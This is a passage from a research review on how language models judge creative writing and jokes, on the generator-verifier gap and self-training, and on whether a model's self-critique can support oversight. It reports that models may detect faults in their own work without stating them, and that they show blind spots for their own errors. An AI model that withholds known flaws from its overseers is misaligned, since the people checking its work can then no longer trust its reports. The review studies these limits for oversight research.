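Training raised a small Llama model's score by about 20 points and put it ahead of much larger models, much as GPT-4o had learned to rank cartoon captions from votes. Trained judges were less accurate when they explained their choice before making it. Fein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning adds noise to judgments of literary quality. The judges may also have learned preferences that differ from the voters', because they learned to reason from explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the voters only 70% of the time.

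The researchers then tested whether the trained judge could also assess stories written by models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote a large batch of stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and the worst in each batch. When 46 crowd workers compared the two, they chose the judge's top pick 57% of the time and its bottom pick 41%. The margin is narrow for stories ranked first and last, so either the stories hardly differed in quality or training on Reddit's amateur fiction did little to help the judge tell them apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge on Reddit stories, did no better than chance on these pairs.

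Claude's failure is a reason to be cautious about Qwen's apparent success at choosing among its own drafts, where GPT-5.2 judged the results instead of a group of readers. But the two tests aren't equivalent, because Claude judged other models' stories in pairs chosen by a reward model, while Qwen compared all of its own drafts.

Some newer judges give reasons for their verdicts but still learn from people. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, used more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had compared. The screenwriters gave no reasons, so Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied them. The researchers kept an explanation only if Gemini chose the screenwriters' favorite with the stories shown in either order, which left about 1,400 pairs. If Gemini judged all the pairs, it passed this check on at most 35% of them. A judge that flipped a coin each time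 would pass on 25%, and one that picked a story at random but kept the same choice in both orders would pass on 50%. Gemini was evidently swayed by the order of the stories, often disagreed with the screenwriters, or both.

After learning to imitate these explanations, the judge practiced on the remaining pairs with reinforcement learning, earning +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. It then agreed with screenwriters on 68% of 500 test pairs. That result isn't necessarily worse than the 78% on Reddit stories, because the pairs and the readers were different. For some of the practice pairs, the right choice was the one several leading models agreed on, with no human verdict. The judge can learn the models' shared preferences from those pairs, including any that readers don't share.

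*EnGRICH* (2026) trains its judges on critiques written by people. It includes LitBench among its tests and presents every pair in both orders to offset position bias.

### Judging with a checklist

Developers can also break quality into smaller questions, as the Torrance Test did. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind writing tool with an automatic rater. The rater uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to score a story against 63 statements drawn from writing manuals and the Torrance Test, for example that the story has a clear climax or that its characters have both strengths and weaknesses. Gemini has to argue for each possible score from 1 to 5 before choosing one. The rater's preferences between pairs of screenplays had a correlation of .72 with people's, and an improved version reached .83.

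This is far from the near-zero correlations of 2023. However, the tasks differ, and the developers had tuned the rater on experts' preferences, so .83 would overstate the rater's performance if any pairs were used in both the tuning and the test.

A much lower figure comes from Zou and Xu (2026), in *QUIET*. They had 12 models fill in 36 blanks in stories, each with a stated condition, such as that the text must explain what is wrong with the narrator's brain. Later blanks depend on earlier ones. If the narrator's brain can't tell men from women, what happens at school has to follow from that. LLM judges rate how well each answer meets its condition, and a formula combines this with a measure of surprise:

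score = satisfaction × (1 + surprise)

An answer that breaks the condition scores zero, however inventive it is.

The judges agreed only weakly on whether a passage explains something (Krippendorff's alpha was .27), even though that should depend much less on taste than whether the passage is beautiful. Replacing the six-point scale with three levels barely changed alpha. Zou and Xu conclude that the judges apply different standards, which a simpler scale can't correct.

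The contrast between Fabula and QUIET is smaller than .83 and .27 suggest, partly because one figure compares a model with people and the other compares models with each other. Fabula's rater also averages 63 scores for each story, so many of the errors cancel out, while alpha in QUIET measures agreement on individual answers. The experts of 2023 likewise agreed more on a story's total than on single tests. QUIET's totals put GPT-3.5 clearly last, with 6.44 out of 14, but the other eleven models were close together, between 7.46 and 8.69.

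### Does critique improve a story?

A judge choosing the best draft only has to prefer one text to another. Critique is harder because the critic has to name specific faults, and the writer then has to fix them without causing new ones. In Li, Song and colleagues' *LLM Review* (2026), three copies of a model take on different personas, such as a humanistic writer and an ecological one, and each writes a science fiction story of about 300 words. They critique each other's drafts, and then each revises its own without seeing the others' revisions, which is meant to keep the stories from converging.

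GPT-4o scored the stories from 0 to 5 on qualities such as character depth and speculative logic. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote them, the average over five qualities was 3.54 for a single draft and 4.00 after three rounds of review. The stories also became less like a collection of classic science fiction in vocabulary and content, although this difference can come from randomness as well as originality.

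It isn't clear that critique caused the improvement. In one alternative the researchers tested, the copies read each other's drafts and rewrote their own without a formal round of criticism, and the stories scored 3.84. Two other methods that included criticism, one from a teacher and one in a debate, scored only 3.64 and 3.74. Review also takes about nine times as much computation as a single draft, so a fairer comparison would let the model write nine drafts and pick the best.

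The spread of the scores suggests another explanation. On each quality, the standard deviation was about 1.1 for single drafts and 0.2 to 0.3 for reviewed stories. If 9% of the single drafts had scored 0 and the rest about 3.9, the average would be 3.54 and the standard deviation 1.1, almost exactly as reported. In that case, review would mainly have fixed a few failed drafts and hardly improved the typical story. Other distributions could produce the same figures, so checking this explanation would require the individual scores.

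Nine students rated the reviewed stories, and their average scores correlated with GPT-4o's at .61 to .69, depending on the quality being rated. GPT-4o was therefore a reasonable judge of these stories. But the students didn't rate any single drafts, so we can't tell from their scores whether readers like the stories better after review.

The researchers also suspected self-preference when GPT-4o was both writer and judge, because its stories got the highest scores despite being less novel by most automatic measures. But their lead over the small Llama model's stories was only about 0.13 points, and a much larger model might well write slightly better stories. Human ratings would be needed to tell whether the higher scores reflect self-preference or better writing.

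Fabula can use critique to choose between drafts instead of revising one. It generates several versions of an outline or scene, has the model act as an expert editor and list the strengths and weaknesses of each, and keeps the version that comes out best. Mirowski and colleagues report that this significantly improved the stories in their evaluations but made the waits much longer.

The professional writers who tried the tool praised its scene structure, but several found the prose generic or corny. In earlier interviews, some had asked for more unexpected material, and two wanted a dial for absurdity. One of the automatic rater's statements is that the story contains no inconsistencies or contradictions. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that a rater built to reduce inconsistencies may also filter out the oddities that experienced writers use as starting points.

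## Why is judging sometimes easier than producing and sometimes harder?

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why a model may judge better or worse than it produces. The search account is that producing requires finding a good text among a vast number of bad ones, while judging only requires recognizing it. The training account is that developers train models to reproduce expert text, so a model can learn to write things it doesn't comprehend. The surface-similarity account is that models judge a text by how closely it resembles examples they know. The audience account is that models comprehend jokes and stories well enough but lack data on whose taste counts. More than one account can be true, since finding plot holes and predicting caption votes may be hard for different reasons.

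### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. In a network of 12 towns, there are nearly 20 million possible round trips, and perhaps only one of them uses only roads that exist. Checking a proposed trip takes 12 lookups, one per road. Computer scientists generally believe no method can find such a trip quickly in every large network, but checking one stays quick.

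In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, to choose between two orderings of the points in a network, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle (a route that follows existing connections, visits every point once and returns to the start). The model chose correctly 99.3% of the time on new networks, but when asked to write a Hamiltonian cycle, it never succeeded, even for networks it had trained on. Choosing is somewhat easier than checking a single route, because one of the two options is always right and a single missing connection rules out the other.

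They also proved that a model can learn to judge without learning to produce. Their theorem concerns implicit reward models, which turn a language model's own probabilities into scores:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β [ln π(*y*|*x*) − ln π₀(*y*|*x*)]

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the trained model answers the prompt *x* with the text *y*, π₀ is the same probability before training, and β is a positive constant. The score depends on how much training changed the probability, not on how high it is. Suppose the correct answers to a prompt start with a combined probability of one in a billion. Training then doubles the probability of each correct answer and very slightly lowers all the others. Every correct answer now scores β ln 2 and every incorrect one scores just below 0, so the model ranks them perfectly. But it would still need about 500 million attempts, on average, to write a correct answer.

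In general, an implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one even if

π(correct|*x*) ≤ π₀(correct|*x*) · *e*^(δ/β)

The model's chance of writing a correct answer need not grow by more than a fixed factor. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, and the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce one.

A short check helps only if the model can carry it out, as Song and colleagues found with 4×4 Sudoku. A solver has to fill every row, column and 2×2 box with the numbers 1 to 4, so checking a finished grid means looking at 12 groups of four. The researchers compared all of a model's answers with the ones it had approved. The table shows their results for three sizes of Qwen-2, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on Sudoku and on trivia questions.

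| | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct answers | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku, gain from self-checking (points) | 0.0 | −0.1 | +17.0 |
| Trivia, correct answers | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Trivia, gain from self-checking (points) | 0.0 | +0.8 | +0.3 |

Self-checking nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy on Sudoku but did not help smaller models. Smaller models did gain on school mathematics, even though solving and checking seem closer in difficulty there. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many worked examples of checking mathematics during training but few of checking Sudoku. If so, the search account explains why some problems are easier to check than to solve, while the training account explains which models can benefit.

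In mathematics, the relative gap, which is the gain divided by the room for improvement, rose steadily with training computation when models wrote out their reasons before giving a score. Not every method of checking produced this trend. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and the smallest models had no gap. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the trend is more useful than the figures.

### Why a joke or a long plot may have no cheap check

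A pun is easy to check because a dictionary confirms that "dough" has two meanings and "pastry" doesn't. The only way to check whether a joke is funny is to tell it to an audience. If the search account is right, models should find it easier to detect puns than to write them, but should not find it easier to rank jokes than to write them.

Two sentences are enough to prove that a plot contradicts itself, but finding them requires a search that grows with the length of the story. Confirming a plot hole that someone else has reported should be much easier.

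Producing can be easier than judging when there are many right answers. Any programmer can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. Similarly, a storyteller can avoid contradictions by keeping the plot simple, but a judge has to assess whatever story is submitted, however complicated.

### What models learn first

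West and colleagues proposed the training account to explain why models might write better than they comprehend. But Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to confirm new facts before they could produce them. They invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences about each. They trained eight models from four families on these sentences alone and tested them during training. All eight learned in this order, and at some points a model confirmed facts at well above chance while producing almost none.

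The models also forgot in the reverse order. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then leveled off.

These results seem to conflict with the trivia questions, on which Song and colleagues found almost no gap. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the trivia facts often enough for both abilities to catch up. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the largest model's accuracy of 41.5%, unless it had learned some facts thoroughly and others not at all. Davidson and colleagues also supplied the wrong answers in their test, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own. A model that has learned something false will both write it and approve it, so checking its own answer can't catch the error.

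The training account may still hold for jokes and stories, because a joke, unlike a single fact, follows a form that other jokes share. A model can learn the form of a riddle from thousands of examples without learning what makes any of them work. It has probably read far fewer failed riddles with explanations of what went wrong.

Davidson and colleagues also changed the answers to their invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then produced the new answer but confirmed both the old and the new one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder version of this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They were less likely to reject a wrong song for a chart position if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. The models seem to have relied partly on whether the song and position were associated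 in memory, which is closer to recognizing something familiar than to checking it.

### Choosing the right answer without seeing the question

Judging by familiarity can work well on a test. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions. On a two-option test of truthfulness, it picked the right answer 83% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which may have given them a recognizable style. The small model that learned to detect plot holes in FlawedFictions may have used a similar shortcut.

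Such scores prove that a shortcut exists, but not that a model uses it when it can see the question. In another experiment, Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B difficult mathematics problems with and without answer options. Agreement between the two formats on which problems it could solve was low (.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the results differed, the model had usually picked the right option for a problem it could not solve without options. Judging therefore seems easier partly because of the test format.

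Razin and colleagues found that the same language model can judge more or less superficially depending on how researchers obtain a score from it. They trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same preferences. The explicit models add a small layer that computes a score from the language model's internal representation of the text. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, the explicit models usually ranked them more accurately than the implicit ones did. The implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

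The cause is how training changes the scores. In an implicit reward model, raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of another answer that means the same thing in different words, and can even lower it. A model that prefers the wrong joke may therefore comprehend both jokes but score them too much by their wording.

### Writing for any audience and judging for a particular one

A writer succeeds with any of the many jokes that would please the audience. A judge has to rank particular jokes as a particular audience would, even when they are almost equally good, which takes more detailed knowledge of the audience's taste. This could explain why a model can write jokes nearly as funny as average human ones but still rank other people's jokes poorly.

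Zhou and colleagues' caption experiment is the best evidence for the audience account, because examples of voters' choices improved GPT-4o's rankings far more than explanations of the jokes did. Telling the model to judge as a particular kind of person helped little, if at all, so describing an audience to it is evidently no substitute for showing it what that audience liked.

### Does training one ability improve the other?

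If producing and judging draw on the same skill, practice at one should improve the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested this in mathematics. They trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models, one only to solve problems and the other only to judge its own solutions. The table shows how accurately each copy judged another model's solutions, and its average accuracy at solving problems from six benchmarks.

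| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging, before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Judging, after practice at solving | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Judging, after practice at judging | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| Solving, after practice at solving | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Solving, after practice at judging | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |

Practice at judging made the models about as good at solving as practice at solving did. But practice at solving improved the two smaller models' judging less than practice at judging did. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to produce doesn't bring a corresponding improvement in judging, but in their largest model, practice at solving improved judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from practice at judging.

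The transfer from judging to solving makes sense because a model often has to work through a competition problem to decide whether an answer is right, so practice at judging includes practice at solving. These answers can't be checked quickly the way a proposed Hamiltonian cycle can. *Variation in Verification* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were consistently better judges. On hard problems, judging ability stayed flat until models were good enough at solving. On easy problems, strong solvers of similar ability differed widely as judges.

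By the same reasoning, training a model to detect plot holes might improve its stories if detecting them requires it to keep track of where each character is and what each one knows.

The search account has also been used to explain why an indirect method of training works so well. Developers often train a reward model on people's preferences and then use its scores to train the writer, although they could train the writer on the preferences directly. The extra step adds no information. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that under ideal conditions both methods give the same result, provided that the writer and the reward model can represent the same set of preferences. In practice the indirect method usually works better. They found most support for the explanation that a simple judge is easier to learn from limited data than a good writer, and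 that the writer then only has to search among the ways of writing that this judge would rate best.

Razin and colleagues' theorem limits how widely this explanation applies. A language model trained directly on preferences is also an implicit reward model, and the theorem shows that it can learn to judge accurately without learning to write well. The difficulty of writing therefore can't be why implicit reward models often judge less accurately than explicit ones. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit models' sensitivity to wording.

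### Practicing on a word game

For jokes and stories, the closest experiment is one by Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*. They wanted to train models for creativity, but people disagree about what is creative, so they used the word game Codenames, in which success is measurable. One player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue that links them. A partner who doesn't know the targets has to pick them out. "Platform", for instance, could link a chair, an altar and a stage. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models in both roles, with the reward

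reward = (share of targets guessed) − (share of non-targets guessed) − (share of guesses not on the board)

A partner who picks three of the four targets and one of the five other words on the board earns 3/4 − 1/5, or .55. When the model gave the clue, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the guesses, so a good clue was one that led Gemini to the targets.

The researchers then tested the models on matching *New Yorker* captions to cartoons and explaining the jokes, but not on ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the explanations.

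| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, before and after | 40.6% → 43.3% | 53.6% → 53.9% | 57.1% → 59.6% |
| Explanation score, before and after | 2.09 → 2.19 | 2.49 → 2.55 | 2.78 → 2.85 |
| Short-story creativity score, before and after | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |

All three models improved slightly at both comprehension tasks, but only the largest wrote more creative short stories, according to the same judge. The gains are consistent with a shared skill of linking distant ideas, which both captions and clues require. But every model practiced both giving clues and guessing, so the experiment can't show whether producing or comprehending led to the gains. It also didn't include similar training on a task without word associations, so general practice at reasoning could explain them too. The two smaller models did improve on most of the mathematics and science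 tests.

Researchers could use the game to test the audience account by training one model with Gemini as the guesser and another with people, then having each model give clues to the other's guesser. If both models' clues worked mainly for the kind of guesser they trained with, the models would have learned what suits that audience as well as how to give clues in general.

### What happens when a model learns from its own judgments

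A model that judges better than it produces can train on the drafts it prefers. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, described this process with two equations:

d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α(*kG* − *b*)

d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β(*kG* − *b*)

*U*ₛ is the model's average uncertainty about a single answer, and *U*ᵥ is its uncertainty about the answer it picks from several. Lower values are better. *G* is the gap between them, *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ, and the other letters are constants, with α larger than β. Both abilities improve as long as there is a gap, but the solver improves faster, so the gap shrinks exponentially and progress stops:

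*G*(*t*) = *b*/*k* + (*G*₀ − *b*/*k*) *e*^(−*k*(α−β)*t*)

Suppose the gap starts at 0.4, *b* is 0 and α is three times β. The solver's uncertainty then falls by 0.6 and the verifier's by 0.2 before the two are equal. For a solver of given ability, a larger initial gap means a larger total improvement.

The equations closely fitted the uncertainties of Phi-4-mini, a small model, over ten rounds of training on mathematics, during which its accuracy on the harder of two sets of training problems rose from 30% to 45%. However, an exponential curve will fit almost any quantity that improves quickly and then levels off. The gap is also partly built into the definitions. The model discards drafts it scores poorly and keeps the one it rates most probable for its length, so the chosen answer will normally have lower uncertainty whether or not it is better.

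Song and colleagues also found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of self-training, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. The models' answers became less varied as well. After self-training, a model given many attempts at a problem was less likely to get any of them right, perhaps because it had failed to recognize rare correct answers and so learned to stop producing them.

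Self-training can also make accuracy collapse instead of levelling off. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on its own most common answers, its accuracy on new problems at first rose about as fast as it did with training on the true answers. With one set of training problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees that its repeated attempts at a problem agree. Sun and colleagues' equations cannot describe this collapse because they assume that both abilities improve until they level off.

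In fiction, a judge that gives higher scores to ornate prose could have a similar effect, making drafts more ornate and more alike while readers lose interest.

### Which predictions fail?

The four accounts make different predictions about the tasks in the experiments on jokes and stories.

| Account | Detection | Explanation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Easier than writing if there is a short check, harder in long plots | Easier than writing, since someone has already found the joke | Easier than writing only if quality has a check |
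| Training | Good if training included many similar verdicts | Fluent even when there is no joke | Poor if training included few comparisons |
| Surface similarity | Good on typical examples, poor on near copies | Better for familiar jokes than new ones | Biased toward a familiar style |
| Audience | No special difficulty | No special difficulty | Poor until the model learns the audience's choices |

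The search account correctly predicts that long plots are harder to check than short ones, and that the best models of 2024 explained puns better than they wrote them. But it can't explain the failures in *Pun Unintended*, where models still accepted sentences as puns after the punning word was removed, although a dictionary would have exposed the error. GPT-4o also confirmed many proposed plot holes that people rejected, even with the suspicious lines marked. As with Sudoku, a quick check existed, but the models didn't carry it out reliably. The account also can't explain why judging helped in Rubric Curriculum RL, where a small model's comparisons of its own stories led to stories that professionals preferred, even though literary quality has no quick check.

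The training account predicts explanations like the one ChatGPT gave for the meaningless "a-cookie-dized", since models can learn to imitate explanations as they do other texts. The account fits explanations of real jokes less well. People seldom publish these, so models should have had little to imitate, but explaining jokes turned out to be one of their strengths.

Surface similarity best fits the results for altered puns, since "Long fairy tales have a tendency to brag gone" looks and sounds almost like the original. It also fits Llama's preference for stories with predictable wording. It fits the plot-hole results less well. Two untrained models detected plot holes about as well when the stories without them were also machine-written, so they weren't relying on the style of the edits. In Wan and Chen's test, a 2026 model detected explicit contradictions just as well after 100,000 words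 of story, which would be hard to do by resemblance alone.

If the audience account is right, only ranking should be difficult, and the large gain from voters' choices supports this account. But it can't explain why the judges in the oogiri study gave fairly high relevance scores to answers taken from other prompts, or why models chose white cards by their position in a list. It also doesn't apply to plot holes, which don't depend on taste.

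Researchers could test whether a model that has learned to rank captions from votes has learned what an audience finds funny or only what popular captions look like. They could change one word in each winning caption so that it stays polished but the joke no longer works. The altered captions should drop in the ranking if the model has learned what an audience finds funny, and otherwise stay near the top.

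## Can a model's criticism of its own work be relied on for oversight?

People who oversee an AI model have to find the faults in its work, which gets harder as the work gets longer and more technical. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that help people supervise AI work they can't fully check themselves. Self-critique, in which a model criticizes its own output, is one of the easiest of these methods to set up because it doesn't require a second model. But it only helps if the model's criticism identifies faults that the model missed while producing the work.

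### How developers use self-critique

The simplest use of a model's self-criticism is to revise a draft. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models satisfiability problems, logic puzzles in which the solver sets each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite checked its solutions clause by clause and revised them, its accuracy rose from 61% to 83%.

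Developers can also turn the criticism into a training reward. *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, introduced the best-known version. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and used it to train a model in two stages. In the first, the model answered a harmful request, criticized its answer according to a principle, and rewrote it. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then criticizes its answer because hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal, and rewrites it to advise against hacking. The researchers fine-tuned a model on such revisions. In the second stage, a model chose the better of two answers according to a principle. A preference model learned from these choices, and its scores became the reward in reinforcement learning. People labeled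 which answers were helpful but not which were harmful.

Developers still train models on written principles. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its model Apertus with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values. Rubric Curriculum RL (2026) does something similar for fiction, using a model's comparisons of its own stories as the reward.

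A critic can also point out faults to a person. To build *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus mark each step of other models' reasoning as right or wrong and explain why. People spot-checked the reasoning the two critics agreed on and reviewed the rest more closely. An overseer could use a model's critique of its own work in the same way.

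### Detecting a fault and stating it

Much of the research on this question goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022). They trained models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a short story. In one story, the narrator serves a quiet king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. A summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention the game. Each model learned to write summaries, to label summaries as flawed or not, and to describe the flaw.

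People then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques by the best model. When the same model had also written the summaries, they found flaws in 54% of them alone and 78% with help. Because they might have accepted bad critiques, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Readers found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help, so they still missed more than half. The share of their critiques that were valid hardly changed (73% and 71%), so most of the benefit was real. The Alignment Forum post *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws* calls this kind of help a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful models.

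The researchers also wanted to know whether a model's critiques contain everything it can detect. They compared three quantities:

- *G* (generation) is the average quality of a single summary.
- *D* (discrimination) is the quality of the summary the model picks from two of its own by judging which is less likely to have a flaw.
- *C* (critique) is the quality of the summary chosen by having the model criticize both, with a person judging how valid and severe each critique is.

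*D* − *G* is the generator–verifier gap for two drafts. *C* − *G* is the gain from choosing by critiques, and *D* − *C* measures how much the model can detect but fails to state. Suppose two summaries score 4 and 6 points, so *G* is 5. If the model's yes-or-no judgments pick the better one 80% of the time, *D* is 5.6. If its critiques do so 70% of the time, *C* is 5.4, and *D* − *C* is 0.2 points.

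Both *D* and *C* exceeded *G* unless a model couldn't do the task at all. *D* exceeded *C* for summaries and satisfiability problems, but not for addition or a reading test. For summaries, the difference between *D* and *C* was about the same in small and large models. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express as critiques.

That knowledge isn't always knowledge of a flaw, though. The researchers point out that a model might reject a summary because it recognizes the style of a labeler whose summaries are often flawed, without having noticed anything wrong with this one. On the other hand, the measured difference could be too small, because *C* benefits from a person who throws out invalid critiques, while *D* gets no such help.

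### The argument for relying on self-critique

An overseer who wants to rely on self-critique has to assume four things:

1. The model detects the faults in its own work.
2. It reports the faults it detects.
3. Its errors as a critic differ from its errors as an author.
4. Training on its verdicts doesn't corrupt them.

If all four assumptions are true, a critic that reports no faults is good evidence that the work is sound. But a critic may also report no faults because it can't detect them, or because it detects them and doesn't mention them. The assumption about training matters only when developers use the critic's verdicts as a reward.

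### Do models detect their own faults?

In 2023, models often couldn't tell whether their own reasoning was correct. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and try again without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

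Some earlier studies had reported large gains because the experimenters used the correct answers to stop the revisions as soon as the model was right, so a later revision couldn't spoil a correct answer. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 improved to 89.7% on the same questions, so it mainly lacked the ability to detect when its answer was already correct.

Another reported gain came from a poor first prompt. In an earlier study, revision had raised the score on a constrained writing task from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. They also found that having copies of a model criticize one another was less effective than taking the model's most common answer. With nine responses per arithmetic problem, debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%.

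Newer results are mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models that anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic, and 9 of 26 on questions about causes. The result depends on how good the model was to begin with:

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*

*A* is the accuracy of the first answers, *R* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *H* is the share of correct answers that revision makes wrong. The table shows four cases.

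| Model and task | First answers correct | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one spoiled far fewer correct ones, but only the smaller one gained accuracy, because it had few correct answers to spoil. A model with the same rates of correcting and spoiling as the smaller one would have lost accuracy if it had started above 65%. The smaller model's starting score of 17% on school arithmetic is also suspiciously low. Some of its first answers may have failed because of their format or length, and a second attempt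 would then help even without any real self-criticism.

This is a problem for oversight because people most want to rely on models that are usually right, and those models have the most correct answers that careless criticism could change to wrong ones. The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their answers to the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and instructions that pushed the models harder to change their answers lowered it more.

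A model's first answer contains some of the information needed to decide whether to revise it. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict from that answer, including the model's confidence, whether revision would help. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on the reading questions without revision, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% when a classifier decided. But the classifiers weren't reliable. On the questions about causes, one kept Qwen3-Coder at 56.1% when always revising would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang also used correct answers to train the classifiers, and treats their results as exploratory.

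Stav and colleagues got better results than Huang and Zhang, particularly where answers are easy to check. On the satisfiability problems, revision removed an average of 66% of the models' errors and almost never spoiled a correct answer. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 other tasks from 1 to 100 on how easy their answers are to verify. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more from revision (the rank correlation was .65). A task based on *New Yorker* captions was rated 4 and gained 0.3 points, while one on sarcasm was rated 18 and lost 3.4. Sorting words was rated 74 and gained 7.9.

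Part of these gains may come from the extra work rather than the criticism. Stav and colleagues compared a revised answer with a single first answer, not with the best of several. Their instructions for revising an answer to a logic puzzle also explained how to check each clause, while their instructions for solving the puzzle did not. Extra work can't easily explain why captions gained so little, though, since they got extra work too.

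### Do models report what they detect?

A model can detect that something is wrong without being able to identify what. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) found a clear example in a system that generates, criticizes, and edits images. The system corrects its own work, but its generator, critic, and editor are separate models. The prompts are simple requests, such as one for four handbags, so a program can check whether the images meet them.

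The critic, Qwen3-VL-8B, was much better at detecting faults than at diagnosing them. It approved 89% of the correct images and only 12% of the faulty ones, but it named the right fault in just 39% of the faulty images. It sent another 35% for review without a diagnosis and gave a wrong diagnosis for the rest. For images with too few objects, it sent the editor 84 instructions to remove objects and only 33 to add them. After training on correct diagnoses, its rate of fully correct diagnoses rose from 33% to 71%.

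Even when the researchers gave the editor the right instructions for every faulty image, it failed to fix 61% of those from an older generator and 68% of those from a newer one. Measuring only the final answer doesn't show whether the criticism was bad or the repair failed. Zhang's models may have recognized some of the errors they left uncorrected but been unable to fix them.

Models may also keep quiet about an error because it appears in their own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into a user's message or into the beginning of the model's answer, which the model then continued. In one example, a model that had apparently just written that 1 + 1 is 3 stopped there, but it corrected the same claim when it came from the user. The size of this blind spot is

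blind spot = 1 − *P*(correct | error in the model's answer) / *P*(correct | error in the user's message)

where *P* is the probability that the model ends up with the correct answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message and 28% of those in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

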